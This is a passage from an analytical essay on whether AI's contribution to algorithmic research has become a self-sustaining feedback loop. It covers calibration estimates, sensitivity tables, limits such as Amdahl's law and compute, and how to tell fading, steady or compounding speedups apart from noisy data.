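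The return to research corresponds to *k*/*b* in the simple model. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both grow about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. A unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one step in the natural logarithm) and adds about 6.5 index points. Effort must therefore rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each index point.

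To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes no uplift from the earlier model and uses the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey as a generous figure for the later one. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point increases research effort by about 9%. By these estimates, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

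Fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse this conclusion.

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Labour supplies only 55% of research effort, as in Greenblatt's model | 15% | 5% |
| The whole fourfold uplift came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year, not 3 | 7% | 9% |

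The last row uses a 2026 estimate, also cited in the paper, of progress across all stages of training. The third row may matter most, because the usefulness of AI for research has probably not grown evenly. Developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, but many researchers now rely on it for most of their code. But research effort has also grown faster since companies began to run large numbers of agents. If algorithms didn't improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is below 1 and the loop needs a larger gain per point.

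In a July note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic. They are more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging whether the loop has crossed the threshold.

The model leaves out some forces that could weaken the loop. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. By Amdahl's law, even a 100-fold improvement in a process that uses half of the computing power makes training less than twice as efficient, so progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the rest. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case a company without more chips would gain little from them.

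Better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which could strengthen the loop. This is slower than improving software, since companies have to build data centres and find the electricity to run them. But it makes the assumption of fixed computing power less realistic over several years.

### Why a doubling fits more than one future

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. One year of faster progress can't establish that the acceleration is compounding. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 6 index points every half-year. In each of the three futures below, they gain 24 points in the first year, twice the old rate.

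| Half-year | The speedup fades | The speedup is permanent but doesn't grow | The speedup compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Third | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Fourth | 7 | 12 | 27 |

The gains in the two halves of the first year differ by only four points in the outer columns. If the error in each measured ability has a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of that difference is 2 × √6 = 4.9 points, so we can't distinguish these futures using the first year's data. In the second year, the total gains are 15, 24 and 47 points, each with a standard error of 2.8. The compounding case would be clear by then, and its eight-point difference from the permanent speedup would already be visible in the third half-year.

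The company might have bought chips faster, so even clear growth in the third column would not prove that AI improvements are speeding up further improvements. Analysts would have to subtract the contribution of additional staff and computing power and check whether the remaining growth still accelerates. They would also need swap tests showing that each new model is better at improving AI than the last, and repeated measurements of how much research effort each new index point adds.

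Companies already have much of the data needed to tell whether their progress has sped up, and why. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. A company could test how much computing power limits its research by randomly giving some teams more of it and others more AI labour, though that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring almost as much progress as doubling both, computing power is not yet the main limit.
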